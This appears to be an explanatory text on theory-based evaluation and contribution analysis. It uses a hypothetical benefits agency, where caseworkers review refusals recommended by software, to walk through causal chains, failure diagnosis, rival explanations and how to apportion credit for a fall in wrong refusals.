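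Repairing the link that loses the most cases does not necessarily produce the most corrections. Examination loses 288 wrong refusals and noticing loses 216. But perfect examination alone would produce only about 104 more corrections, because half of the additional wrong refusals examined would go unnoticed. Perfect noticing alone would produce about 156 more.

An evaluator cannot tell from an overall score which link failed. Suppose the evaluator seeds 100 errors, one per file, and caseworkers examine 60 of the files, notice 30 errors and override 24. Another group might examine all 100 files, notice only 30 errors and also override 24. To tell these two groups apart, the evaluator needs a second source of evidence, such as a log of which documents each caseworker opened.

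The calculation of 288 corrections also assumes that repairing one link leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a proper examination takes twenty minutes, and correct refusals pass through the first two links at the same rates as wrong ones. Caseworkers now examine 5,400 files a year, which takes 1,800 hours, and examining all 10,000 would take about 3,330 hours. If managers required this without hiring anyone, each file would get less than eleven minutes. If the noticing rate then fell from 50% to 30%, the agency would correct about 173 errors, only 17 more than before.

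The files that caseworkers skip may also differ from those they examine. If caseworkers mostly open files that look odd, errors in the skipped files may be harder to spot, and the 50% rate would not apply to them. The evaluator could check this by asking caseworkers to examine a random sample of files they would otherwise skip.

This chain follows only the wrong refusals, so it leaves out any mistakes that caseworkers introduce by overriding some of the 9,200 correct ones.

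### Implementation theory and programme theory

The split between 132 and 512 follows a distinction from Weiss's 1997 article. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an evaluator's essay on that article, quotes both definitions. Implementation theory concerns how staff carry out a programme, and assumes that the desired results will follow if they do so as planned, with enough quality and intensity. Programme theory concerns the mechanisms between the delivery of a service and its outcomes, especially how participants respond. For the review rule, implementation theory covers sending each refusal to a caseworker and having her examine it, while programme theory covers the belief that a person who examines a file will notice a mistake, reject it and prevail.

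Terms vary, and Mayne (2015), in *Useful Theory of Change Models*, found little agreement even on what a theory of change comprises. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat uses "intervention theory" for the behavioural assumptions that Weiss put under programme theory. BetterEvaluation, an online resource for evaluators, distinguishes change theory from action theory. Its action theory includes the level of success that each result must reach to produce the final impact, which many diagrams omit. If the agency wants to correct half of its wrong refusals and the five links are equally strong, each link needs a success rate of about 87%, since 0.87 to the fifth power is roughly 0.5. Only the first and last links now reach that rate.

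Implementation failure means that the agency did not carry out the rule as its theory requires. Theory failure means that it did, but the expected effect did not follow. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* traces this distinction to Suchman's 1967 book. Suchman later drew the line in a slightly different place, in a model that Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976) reproduce in *Evaluation Research*. In that model, an activity sets off a causal process, which produces the desired effect. Suchman called it programme failure when the activity did not set off the process, and theory failure when the process did not produce the effect.

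The difference matters when caseworkers examine every file and notice nothing. On the definitions above, the theory has failed, because the agency has done what the rule requires. In Suchman's model, the programme has failed, because the activity has not set off the causal process. Two evaluators could agree on every fact about the agency and still report opposite diagnoses, so each should state how they distinguish the two kinds of failure.

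### Control and influence

Mayne and other evaluators also sort the steps of a theory by how much power the intervention has over them, often by drawing three circles. The inner circle holds what the intervention's managers directly control, such as their own activities. The middle circle holds what they influence directly, through the people they deal with, and the outer circle holds what they influence only indirectly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat labels links and assumptions in much the same way and adds a label for those outside the intervention's influence. In its example, a government programme trains organisations to manage by results. The programme directly influences the first link, from its training to the organisations' new abilities, but the last link, from using information on results to performing better, is outside its influence.

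In the benefits agency, managers control which files go to caseworkers and how many caseworkers they employ. They directly influence whether caseworkers examine the files and dare to disagree, but only indirectly influence what an appeal tribunal later decides. The legislature that passed the rule controls only its wording. It can influence the number of caseworkers through funding, inspection or penalties, but it doesn't control that number. The evaluator therefore has to say whose intervention the circles describe.

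Mayne calls an assumption at-risk if it is unlikely to hold, such as an assumption that another body will do something new when nobody is encouraging it to. Before a rule takes effect, he treats an at-risk assumption as a potential gap in the design, to be closed by some corrective action. Once the rule has been running for a while, the assumption is a place for the evaluator to look first. If the legislature assumed that agencies would hire enough caseworkers but provided neither money nor a minimum staffing level, the examination link is at risk from the start.

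### Mayne's tests of a sound theory

Mayne lists twelve questions that an evaluator can ask about a theory of change before collecting new data. Six concern its structure. The evaluator asks whether readers can understand the theory, whether it defines its results and assumptions well, whether its timing is plausible, and whether its steps follow logically. Each assumption should also be necessary, or nearly so, and independent of the others. The other six concern plausibility: whether people generally agree on the theory, whether they can measure its main parts, whether its assumptions are likely to hold and to last, whether each link has everything it needs, and whether the effort matches the expected results.

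The review rule has weaknesses on several of these questions. "Caseworkers have enough time" and "caseloads are manageable" are one assumption, not two independent ones, and listing both would make the examination link look better supported than it is. A complete file and twenty minutes are not sufficient for a caseworker who was never trained in the custody rules. An agency with one reviewer cannot expect to examine every refusal if the effort required is 3,330 hours a year. The assumption behind the noticing link may not last, because caseworkers may lose the skills it depends on after years with the software.

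Mayne treats soundness as a matter of degree and expects people to improve a theory over time. He also says that a theory can pass these tests and still be false, since they mostly check logic and prior evidence. The evaluation itself tests whether the steps happened.

### When the rule's backers hold different theories

People often support the same rule for different reasons. Weiss imagines a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants children to show what they have learned before they receive approval. Their efforts may cancel each other out. She recommends asking practitioners to state their assumptions and try to reach a consensus, which she expects to be painful but good for the programme. Stating the theory publicly may also be politically risky, because it gives critics something to attack.

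If the disagreement persists, Mayne advises building more than one theory and checking each against reality. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests concentrating on the points where the theories differ. Several theories may also be true at once. Weiss gives the example of a counselling programme that could help a young woman through emotional support, the counsellor's example, practical advice about jobs and money, or referral to other services. Weiss would follow each route and give one up only when the evidence indicates that its effects have stopped.

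Suppose the legislators who passed the review rule expect caseworkers to stop the software's errors one at a time, while the agency's managers expect caseworkers' overrides to help developers find and fix its mistakes. Both groups expect fewer wrong refusals, so a drop in them would not show which group is right. The number of overrides can help, because it should fall as the software improves if the managers are right, whereas a fall is a bad sign if caseworkers are only stopping individual errors and the software has not changed.

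Suppose wrong recommendations drop from 800 to 400 a year, and caseworkers still correct 19.4% of them. Corrections fall from 156 to 78, which looks like failure to a legislator who counts corrections. But the number of wrongly refused claimants also halves, from 644 to 322. The evaluator would then check whether the developers used the overrides to fix the software. If they fixed it for some other reason, neither theory explains the improvement.

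The two theories also differ in when human judgement takes effect. Under the filter theory, a caseworker's judgement has to change the decision in front of her. Under the teacher theory, it may change only later decisions, so a claimant whose caseworker is ignored today has no remedy. If the rule is meant to let people correct decisions that affect them now, improving later decisions is not enough.

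### Reading the pattern of results

*The Essence of Program Theory*, the opening chapter of Sue Funnell and Patricia Rogers's *Purposeful Program Theory* (2011), explains diagnosis with an imaginary scheme that gives people seven apples a week to improve their health. Suppose the theory is that apples improve health by raising vitamin C levels. If health does not improve, the evaluator checks whether the scheme delivered the apples, whether people ate them and whether their vitamin C levels rose. If health improves but vitamin C levels do not, the apples may have worked in some other way, for example by replacing crisps and doughnuts, or something else may have improved people's health.

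The chapter presents these possibilities in a table. The version below adapts it to the review rule and adds rows for success without the rule and for measurement failure. Here the intermediate change is that caseworkers notice and override more wrong recommendations, and the final result is that fewer people are wrongly refused.

| Carried out? | Intermediate change? | Final result? | Diagnosis | Example in the benefits agency |
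|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Implementation failure | Caseworkers approve refusals unread, so the programme theory remains untested |
| Yes | No | No | Theory failure at an early link | Caseworkers examine files but miss the errors |
| Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure at a later link | Caseworkers override, but supervisors reverse them |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with the theory | Overrides rise and wrong refusals fall, though a rival explanation may still account for it |
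| Yes | No | Yes | Success for the wrong reason | Developers fix the software while caseworkers go on missing errors |
| No | No | Yes | Success without the rule | Developers fix the software and nobody examines the files |
| Yes | In some offices | In some offices | Partial theory failure | Review works only where caseworkers assessed claims by hand before |
| Any | Misrecorded | Misrecorded | Measurement failure | The agency's records cannot detect a real change |

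Even if claimants are better off, the reason for their gains matters. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* explains that it matters when someone wants to improve a programme, expand it or move it elsewhere. Its writer has sometimes found that the centrepiece of a programme did nothing, and that participants benefited most from parts its creators thought unimportant. If the developers' fix caused the improvement, the review rule would have done nothing to preserve human influence, and another agency that copied the rule but used different software would gain little from it.

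A measurement failure can look like the failure in any other row. Suppose the agency learns of wrong refusals only when claimants appeal successfully. Before the rule, all 800 wrong refusals reach claimants, and 20% of those claimants win an appeal, which makes 160 known errors. After the rule, 644 wrong refusals reach claimants, but refusal letters now name a caseworker they can phone, and 25% win an appeal, which makes 161. Known errors have hardly changed, although wrong refusals have fallen by almost a fifth. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator could have independent caseworkers reassess a random sample of refusals from before and after the rule.

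The table's yes and no answers simplify what an evaluator usually finds. The benefits agency doesn't fit neatly into any row, because caseworkers examine 54% of the wrong refusals and notice half of the errors in those. Both kinds of failure occur at once, so the rates are more useful than a single verdict. A yes or no answer requires a threshold, and *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* suggests setting a standard for every link as well as for the final outcome. An evaluator who sets these standards after seeing the results can easily choose ones that favour the rule.

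### Hard cases

An agency requires review but gives each caseworker four minutes per file. Whether this is a failure of implementation or of theory depends on what the rule demands. If the rule, or the official guidance on it, requires enough time for a proper examination, the agency has broken the rule and the failure is one of implementation. If the rule requires only that a caseworker approve each refusal, the agency has complied, and the theory failed because the legislators wrongly assumed that approval would involve examination. An evaluator can usually tell which failure occurred by asking whether an agency could obey every word of the rule and still leave its caseworkers too little time to examine the files.

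The apple scheme raises the same difficulty. *The Essence of Program Theory* classifies apples that people receive but do not eat as a failure of engagement, a sign that the theory of how to change their behaviour does not work. By analogy, files that caseworkers receive but do not examine would count against the theory. But unlike people given apples, who are free to ignore them, a caseworker has a duty as an employee to review the files. She both delivers the rule and is the person whose behaviour it has to change. The 60% examination rate in the benefits case counts as an implementation problem only because the rule is taken to require a real examination.

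More review time may not help caseworkers catch the software's mistakes, so it is worth randomising review time in a trial before anyone blames staffing. If caseworkers with twenty minutes per file notice 80% of seeded errors and those with four minutes notice 20%, the assumption that people can catch these mistakes remains plausible, and the legislature has to secure the time. If both groups notice 20%, hiring more staff would waste money.

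Repeated implementation failure can count against a theory. If one agency in fifty fails to provide time for review, its managers are the likely explanation, but if forty fail, the legislature has probably asked for something that agencies under pressure to cut costs won't do without stronger enforcement. Chatterjee and colleagues argue more generally that recording a programme failure is not enough, because a programme that does not affect the causal process as expected gives grounds to question its theory.

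One of their examples also shows how easily evaluators can take this too far. A Florida county set up a scheme involving thirty-three organisations to coordinate care for people leaving state mental hospitals. After two years, 71.9% of its patients had received services from community agencies, compared with 91.7% in a similar county with no coordinating service. Only 36.3% had their first contact within a month of leaving hospital, compared with 81.3%, and 46.9% went back to hospital, compared with 38.5%.

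Chatterjee and colleagues thought these results lent support to theories that call for changes in social structure along with intensive support for each patient, although they allowed that poor implementation might also be to blame. The results seem to support a narrower conclusion. Coordination was supposed to bring prompt care and did not, so that link failed. The study did little to test whether prompt care keeps people out of hospital, because most patients in the scheme did not get it. If anything, the county with quicker care had fewer returns to hospital, but patients were not randomly assigned to counties, so other differences between the two could explain part of the gap.

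A different problem arises when the agency changes its behaviour to escape the rule. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) argues that linear models of cause and effect are unsuited to regulating AI, because firms restructure their decision processes to avoid regulatory thresholds and compliance can be merely for show. Suppose the benefits agency reprograms its software to ask doubtful claimants for more documents instead of recommending refusal. Some give up, and their claims lapse. Recommended refusals fall from 10,000 to 7,000, and every rate in the chain could stay the same or improve, while people entitled to a benefit go without it.

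Paz's warning is sound, though his empirical evidence comes from engineering students and he extends it to AI by analogy. A chain remains usable if the evaluator adds a first step, in which the agency still treats a refusal as a refusal, and tracks lapsed claims alongside refused ones. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also draws arrows back from later results to earlier steps, since success or failure at one stage can change what people do at another.

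### How often the first theory survives

The first version of a theory is unlikely to be right in every detail. *Theory based evaluation in practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) reviewed six published theory-based evaluations and found that none of the original theories was completely right. The evaluations variously identified unnecessary parts of a programme, located changes on the way to the result, raised new questions, and showed how difficult it was to expand a successful pilot.

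Six published studies are a small sample, and "completely right" is a demanding standard. If each of the fifteen steps in Weiss's job-training example independently had a 90% chance of being right, all fifteen would be right only about one time in five. So finding one faulty step is normal and seldom a reason to abandon a rule. It matters more which step is wrong. If the benefits agency learns that caseworkers notice errors only in files that include the original payslips, it can add the payslips. If caseworkers cannot notice the errors under any conditions, the agency needs a different safeguard.

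Birckmayer and Weiss also found that evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the programme's theory. In the benefits case, a report could include interviews, override figures and processing times, and readers might still not be able to tell whether the noticing link had held. A simple remedy is to organise the findings by link, with the evidence for and against each one.

The evaluator will usually have to revise the theory after the first results, and should then test the revised version on new cases, because an explanation written to fit last year's files will fit them even if it is wrong. If the agency now believes that payslips help caseworkers notice errors, it can include them in a random half of next year's files and compare how many seeded errors caseworkers notice in each half.

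## Contribution analysis in six steps

Every link in a causal chain can hold even when something else, such as a better version of the software, produces most of the result. An evaluator with a good comparison group can separate the two effects. Contribution analysis is for evaluators without one. It takes a lot of work and usually gives a less certain answer than a comparison would, so they should first make sure they need it.

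### Checking for a comparison first

The UK government's advice to explore experiments first applies equally to the benefits agency's review duty. If offices start the duty on different dates, preferably drawn by lot, the evaluator can compare early offices with late ones. If only one region has started, a synthetic control may work. The evaluator combines other regions' past records in the proportions that best match that region's own history, then uses the combination to estimate what would have happened there without the duty.

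Evaluators should also record what the comparison group was doing. Caseworkers in offices without the duty may already check doubtful refusals, so a small difference between the groups could mean that these informal checks work well.

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call for routine pilots, randomised trials and continuing measurement of AI systems, and describe how easily a buyer can give up the chance to do this. A law school almost bought an AI platform on terms that forbade any "test or review" of it, and got the restriction removed only in last-minute negotiations. A benefits agency that accepted such a clause might be unable to run a trial or a seeded-error test, so the evaluator should read the vendor's contract early.

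Contribution analysis becomes a reasonable choice when a duty takes effect everywhere on one day, alongside other changes.

### The question and the theory

Suppose the review duty starts across the whole agency in January. In its first year the number of people wrongly refused a benefit falls from 800 to 403, and the minister asks whether the duty caused the fall.

Mayne's first step is to choose the evaluation question. He thinks that "To what extent did the programme cause the outcome?" often has no meaningful answer when many causes are at work, and prefers to ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. For the duty, the evaluator might ask whether it led caseworkers to correct refusals that would otherwise have stood, and under what conditions. The evaluator should write down the question and how confident the answer must be. Keeping the duty for another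 year, for example, requires less confidence than extending it to every agency in the country.

The evaluator also checks whether an intervention of this size could plausibly have made an important contribution. If the duty covered only refusals of large sums, and these made up 20 of the 800 wrong refusals, it could account for at most 20 of the 397 fewer wrong refusals, and a full analysis would hardly be worth doing.

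The most common problem at this step is that the client has fixed the question before the evaluator arrives. Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire (2011), in *Contribution Analysis Applied*, describe two evaluations their consultancy carried out for a Danish government board. One was of a programme for children with behavioural problems, and the other was of a legal rule, the parental injunction. Under this rule, a municipality can order parents to, for example, make sure their child attends school, and can withhold a benefit payment if they do not comply. Both contracts went out to public tender with the questions already written, which left little room for discussion. The teams had to keep revising the questions during the next three steps, and wrote notes for the client explaining what it meant to study contribution instead of attribution.

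In the second step, the evaluator writes the theory of change. For the duty, this is the five-link chain from the refusal reaching a caseworker to the agency letting her override stand. The evaluator also adds outside influences. Dybdal and colleagues distinguish influencing factors, which strengthen or weaken the intervention's own mechanism, from alternative (or rival) explanations, which involve a separate mechanism. A benefits scandal that makes caseworkers read files more carefully is an influencing factor, because it works through the review. A software update that removes errors is an alternative explanation, because it works whether or not anyone reviews the file.

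The Danish teams found this distinction hard to apply. Their diagram for the parental injunction lists as alternative explanations that money does not guide how parents bring up their children and that a child's behaviour has nothing to do with parenting. These are reasons why the injunction might fail, not other causes that could have brought a truant back to school, such as a new teacher or a change of friends.

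### Existing evidence and the first story

The third step is to gather existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences. For the duty, the evaluator could collect the case system's logs, staffing records and earlier research on how well people catch software errors. She could also read the vendor's release notes and learn that the vendor updated the software in January, the month the duty began. She would miss this update if she looked only for evidence about the duty.

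The Danish teams found that they could not judge a theory before they had this evidence, so they suggest merging the second and third steps. For the injunction, they drew on research into similar financial sanctions in other countries.

In the fourth step the evaluator writes a contribution story, a short account of how the intervention helped produce the result, and looks for its weaknesses. A first story about the duty might be that the agency sent most refusals to caseworkers, who corrected many of them, and wrong refusals halved. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, regards this step as the key to designing the evaluation. He and his colleague Marina Apgar use "causal hotspots" for the parts of the theory that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider is most likely to challenge, and they focus new research on them.

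In 2012, Delahais and Toulemonde proposed a table for sorting the evidence. The version below applies it to the duty and follows the adapted template in Nielsen and Lemire's *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (2026).

| Link assumption | Source of evidence | Confirms or refutes | Effect concerned | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals reach a caseworker | The case system names a reviewer for 90% of refusals | Confirms | Intended, positive | Strong |
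| Caseworkers examine the file | The log shows that they opened the documents in 60% of the files they received | Confirms in part | Intended, positive | Medium |
| Caseworkers notice errors | In interviews, caseworkers say that they do | Confirms | Intended, positive | Weak |
| Overrides stand | The final decision follows 90% of overrides | Confirms | Intended, positive | Strong |
| Overrides are correct | One supervisor remembers caseworkers overriding correct refusals | Refutes | Unintended, negative | Weak |

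The third row is a causal hotspot because the rest of the story depends on caseworkers noticing errors, and they have an obvious interest in saying that they do. Without a table, a fluent story can hide this kind of gap.

The UK government's worked example of a contribution analysis, about an imaginary chatbot on a government website, has a similar weakness. After the chatbot arrives, users are more satisfied and call the help centre less. But the department had overhauled the whole website two months earlier. The evaluators give the chatbot more of the credit because satisfaction improved more after it arrived than after the overhaul. The overhaul could have produced a similar pattern if visitors took a few months to find their way around the new pages. The evaluators also treat more chatbot conversations per user as a sign of success, though people may come back because the chatbot failed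 to answer them the first time.

### New evidence and rival explanations

The fifth step is to collect new evidence where the story is weakest. Mayne's suggestions include surveys, case studies and comparisons of how delivery varied between places or over time. For the duty, the evaluator runs a seeded-error test, and caseworkers notice half of the errors in the files they examine. She also asks independent caseworkers to reassess random samples of the software's recommendations. They estimate that the software made 800 wrong recommendations in the year before the duty and 500 in the year after.

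The rival explanations need the same attention. After their difficulties with the two Danish evaluations, Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal proposed a tool for this in 2012, which they called the Relevant Explanation Finder. As Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, describe the approach, the evaluator lists the main competing mechanisms and influencing factors at the design stage and plans the data needed to judge how important each one is. Evaluators who tried a modified version on a school health project found it useful but wanted simpler criteria, according to Nielsen and Lemire. A simplified list for the duty could look like this:

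| Possible explanation | Kind | Evidence to expect if it is true | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's update removed errors | Rival | Fewer wrong recommendations before a caseworker sees the file | Wrong recommendations fell from 800 to 500 |
| Fewer people claimed | Rival | Fewer claims in total | The number of claims did not change |
| Doubtful claims lapsed instead of ending in refusal | Rival | More lapsed claims | The number of lapsed claims did not change |
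| A scandal made caseworkers more careful | Influencing factor | Higher catch rates in the offices involved | Catch rates were similar in all offices |

Dates can quickly rule out some explanations. Ton and colleagues cite a check that Delahais and Toulemonde used to discard an explanation if the change happened before the supposed cause was in place. The same check applies to the intervention. If caseworkers had begun correcting refusals the previous autumn, the duty could not explain those corrections.

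Evaluators rarely have time to study each rival explanation as closely as the intervention, so Ton and colleagues advise concentrating on the most critical ones. Some rivals can be added to the theory of change as steps. Ton and colleagues also suggest evaluating two interventions together when their effects are too entangled to separate. The vendor's update cannot be an effect of the duty, because it was released in January, before caseworkers had overridden anything. If the vendor had made it in the autumn, using caseworkers' overrides to find the software's mistakes, the duty would have been one of its causes.

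In the sixth step the evaluator revises the story. The revised story for the duty might be that caseworkers corrected about 97 wrong refusals in the first year, in cases where they examined the file and could recognise the error. The vendor's update removed 300 wrong recommendations and so accounts for most of the fall. The evaluator then returns to the fourth step, looks for weaknesses in the new version, and repeats the process until the story is strong enough for the decision it has to support.

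In practice the evaluation often ends before this can happen. Both Danish contracts specified a final report, and the law behind the parental injunction was about to change, so the client needed the results by a certain date. The final reports also gave little attention to alternative explanations, although the teams had planned to cover them. Dybdal and colleagues say this happened because such explanations were hard to define and clients gave them low priority.

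This leaves the findings open to doubt. The evaluators judged the parental injunction effective in 10 of 24 cases and ineffective in 7. They had no measurements from before the injunctions and wrote little about other causes, so some of the ten children might have improved anyway. Dybdal and colleagues suggest that evaluators who must stop after one round should recommend a plan for collecting better data. For the duty, that plan could include reassessing a sample of recommendations every year, which would also show the effect of later software updates.

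### Grounds for a claim and levels of analysis

Mayne gives four grounds for inferring that a programme contributed to a result:

- The theory of change is sound and plausible, and at least some of the key people agree with it.
- The programme carried out its activities.
- Evidence confirms that the expected chain of results occurred.
- The evaluator has examined other influences and either shown that they made no significant contribution or recognised their relative contribution.

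A job-training scheme could meet the first three requirements even if its trainees would have found work anyway, so the fourth is essential. It is also the one the Danish reports neglected. By 2011 Mayne had split it into two requirements, one to take account of other influences and one to disprove alternative explanations.

Yet in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), Mayne argued that outside causes play only a limited role in reaching a contribution claim. His view is reasonable when the evaluator can follow individual cases closely. If a claimant's file contains a wrong recommendation, a caseworker's note explaining the error and a corrected decision, the duty helped that claimant, whatever the vendor did for others. His view is much less convincing for job training, because a trainee's record doesn't show whether she would have found work without the course.

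Mayne also distinguishes three levels of analysis, each of which supports a stronger claim than the one before:

- A minimalist analysis develops the theory of change and confirms that the programme delivered its outputs. Mayne's example is vaccination. Earlier programmes have established that vaccines produce immunity, so it is enough to confirm that people received them.
- An analysis of direct influence also checks that the people whom the programme deals with changed their behaviour as expected, and that the programme helped to bring this about.
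- An analysis of indirect influence also measures some of the later results and tests the assumptions that lead to them.

A minimalist analysis of the review duty would count the refusals that caseworkers approved or overrode. This would be inadequate because nobody can assume that a caseworker who approves a refusal has examined the file, whereas doctors can assume that a vaccine works. An analysis of direct influence would establish whether caseworkers examine files, notice errors and act on them. The evaluator needs an analysis of indirect influence to tell the minister whether fewer people were wrongly refused.

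### The duty as part of a package

A review duty alone cannot correct a wrong refusal. Someone must have time to examine the file, the file must contain the relevant facts, the caseworker must know the rules, and the agency must accept her decision. Mayne's definition of a cause, borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's 1974 book *The Cement of the Universe*, suits this situation. It defines a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Such a cause is usually called an INUS condition, after the initials.

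The duty is insufficient on its own, because it achieves nothing without the time, the facts, the knowledge and the agency's acceptance. It is a necessary part of this package, because without the duty the refusal would go out automatically, however skilled and well-staffed the office. The whole package is sufficient to correct the error, but it is unnecessary, because the claimant could have got the benefit in another way, such as by winning an appeal.

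A part is "necessary" to the package if the package would not be sufficient without it. Suppose the agency also put up posters about the importance of human judgement. If caseworkers would have corrected the same errors without them, the posters are redundant and did not contribute. *A reductive INUS theory of causation* (De Souter, 2025) describes later theories that add stricter tests of this kind to Mackie's. These theories are also the philosophical basis for a family of methods that search data for combinations of causes.

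Mayne's *Making causal claims* calls an intervention that plays this part a contributory cause. An evaluator who finds one should report the whole package, because another agency that copied the duty but gave caseworkers four minutes per file would leave out part of what made the duty work.

The INUS condition is only one of the ideas of causation in Mayne's work. Palenberg (2023), in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*, found four that had influenced him, as Nielsen and Lemire report:

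- On a counterfactual account, a cause makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it.
- On a generative account, a cause produces its effect through a process that the evaluator can trace.
- On a configurational account, causes work in combination, as INUS conditions do.
- On a probabilistic account, as Mayne used the term, an evaluator can infer a causal link with reasonable confidence but without certainty.

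Palenberg concluded that the generative account is central to the method, which also borrows from the configurational and probabilistic accounts. Mayne wrote in 2011 that contribution analysis does not rest on a counterfactual argument. But it still depends partly on counterfactuals, because calling the duty a necessary part of its package implies a claim about what the rest of the package would have done without it.

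The generative and counterfactual accounts can give different answers about the same case. Suppose a caseworker corrects a wrong refusal, but the claimant would have won an appeal a few months later. On the generative account, the duty caused the correction, because the evaluator can trace the whole process from one to the other. On the counterfactual account, the duty brought the benefit forward but did not change whether the claimant received it. If 20% of wrongly refused claimants win on appeal, about 19 of the 97 people whose refusals caseworkers corrected would have received the benefit anyway.

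The reverse can also happen. At their previous rate of catching errors, caseworkers would have corrected about 59 of the errors that the vendor's update removed. For these claimants the review package was in place and would have been sufficient, so on a literal reading of Mackie's definition the duty was a cause of their correct decisions. But no caseworker corrected their claims, because the software had already got them right. This is a good reason to trace what people did as well as list the conditions present. Evaluators should also state whether they are claiming that the duty changed the final result, took part in producing it, or would have been enough to secure it.

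### How much of the fall belongs to the duty

The minister will still want to know how much of the fall in wrong refusals is due to the duty. The evaluator knows that they fell by 397, from 800 to 403, and that the duty and the update both contributed, but the duty's share depends on which of the two she counts first.

If she counts the duty first, caseworkers correct 156 of the old software's 800 wrong refusals, which leaves 644. The update then accounts for the remaining drop to 403. If she counts the update first, it reduces wrong refusals from 800 to 500, and caseworkers then correct 97 of those.

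| Counted first | Credit to the duty | Credit to the update | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 156 (39%) | 241 (61%) | 397 |
| Update | 97 (24%) | 300 (76%) | 397 |

Either cause alone would have prevented the 59 refusals that make up the difference, and she credits them to whichever cause she counts first. If she ignored the update, she would credit the duty with all 397.

The right figure depends on the decision being made. A legislature deciding whether to keep the duty needs the figure of 97, because the agency now has the new software and about 97 more people a year would be wrongly refused if the duty ended. An agency that still runs the old software and is considering the duty needs the figure of 156, provided its caseworkers would perform as well. Averaging the two orders would attribute about 126 to the duty, but that figure doesn't describe the effect of any choice that either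 body faces.

A staggered start would have measured the 97 directly. The agency could have drawn lots to start the duty in half its offices in January and in the other half six months later, with equal caseloads and the updated software in both. Each half would have had about 250 wrong recommendations. The early offices would have left about 201 uncorrected and the late offices all 250. The difference of about 49 for half the agency implies about 97 for the whole. This comparison would not have measured the 156, because no office would have used the old software that year.

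These figures also assume that caseworkers catch the same share of errors after the update as before. If the update removed the errors that were easiest to spot, caseworkers might correct only 10% of the remaining 500, or 50, and wrong refusals would have fallen to 450. To find this out, the evaluator would have to repeat the seeded-error test with the new software.

Ton and colleagues discuss a harder version of the problem. CDC, the UK government's development finance institution, tries to persuade private investors to put money into poorer countries. Sometimes an investment goes ahead only if CDC and another organisation both take part. Each can then claim credit for the whole sum, because the investment would not have happened without it, or for none of the sum, because it could not have secured the investment alone. If both claim the whole sum, a donor who adds up the results counts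 the same money twice.

When two causes can substitute for each other, as the duty and the update can, each gets more credit if the evaluator counts it first. Here the causes depend on each other, so each gets more credit if she counts it last. Ton and colleagues think it is impossible to put a figure on each partner's share when the partners are effective only together.

In other cases they think a cautious range is possible, as with a programme that supported private firms in Ethiopia. Researchers surveyed firms and compared profit growth between those that had and had not used the improved services, allowing for differences such as region and type of product. They also asked firms how much each indicator had changed and how much the programme had influenced the change, then combined the answers into a contribution score. This gave a second estimate, which needed data only from supported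 firms. The researchers used the resulting range of effects in a model of the Ethiopian economy to produce low and high estimates of the jobs created. They applied the gains only to the sectors where case studies had found that the programme improved performance.

For the duty, an evaluator could ask each office's manager how much wrong refusals had changed and how much the duty had influenced the change. All offices received the same update, so she could then check whether wrong refusals fell further in offices that reported more influence. The scores would help her rank causes, compare offices and check other estimates.

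These scores would not solve the order problem, because a manager asked about the duty's influence has to decide, perhaps without noticing, whether to count the 59 disputed cases. Managers may also overrate a duty they worked hard to introduce. Mayne, who co-wrote the paper on these scores, wrote in the same year that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central to a contribution claim. The scores are therefore best treated as supporting evidence.

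### The method's record

Mayne's method is more than 25 years old, but its published record is modest. Nielsen and Lemire searched ten evaluation journals for articles from 2001 to 2023 and found 202, of which only 33 explicitly applied or discussed the method. They reviewed those 33 along with 20 publications by Mayne. Their table of the main ones includes studies of forestry research, the textile industry, school health and support for small businesses. None of them is about AI. The UK government's chatbot case is hypothetical and concerns a tool that the government uses, not a rule on how people and AI share decisions. Nielsen and Lemire did not cover specialist journals outside evaluation, or anything after 2023.

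Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions*, searched more widely but only within health. They searched 15 databases for peer-reviewed studies published between 1999 and 2023 and found seven, on subjects such as nutrition, substance misuse and suicide prevention. The evaluators valued the method for its flexibility and its help in understanding programmes and making decisions, but had trouble deciding how much evidence was enough and managing the resources it required. Because the studies reported their methods so differently, Buetti and colleagues recommend more standard procedures.

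Limited resources restrict what a contribution analysis can cover. Delahais and Toulemonde, who defend the method as structured and traceable, admitted in 2012 that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions in one evaluation. An evaluator of the review duty would therefore do better to study the noticing and overriding links closely than to spread the same effort over every link and every rival explanation.

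Vaessen and Raimondo raised a more basic doubt in 2012, after applying the method to the prizes awarded by UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency. They concluded that the method was not yet a rigorous way of evaluating impact and needed firmer grounds for its causal claims. The evidence table, the Relevant Explanation Finder and Mayne's use of Mackie's account of causes all appeared in the same year, and each partly addresses this doubt. From 2014, several authors, including Mayne, added formal ways of updating confidence in a claim as evidence arrives.

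These improvements make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they do not show that its conclusions are usually right. In most of the applications in Nielsen and Lemire's table, evaluators reported that the method was useful, but they had chosen to use it. None of the main findings in the table comes from checking a contribution claim against the result of a randomised trial. The agency could make such a check possible for the review duty by drawing lots to decide when each office starts. One team could compare early and late offices while another carried out a contribution analysis of the early offices alone, without seeing the comparison. If the second team also found about 97 corrections, evaluators would have better reason to trust the method where no comparison exists.

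Nielsen and Lemire acknowledge that some studies may be contribution analyses in name only. They propose draft quality standards, adapted from those for another theory-based approach, and want leading users of the method to work them out in more detail. For example, evaluators should explain which links they chose to test, combine several kinds of data, and revise the theory in response to the findings. They should also identify the main alternative explanations and test them systematically, which the Danish reports largely failed to do. Nielsen and Lemire helped to build the tradition they are reviewing, since they helped to write the account of the Danish evaluations and to design the Relevant Explanation Finder.

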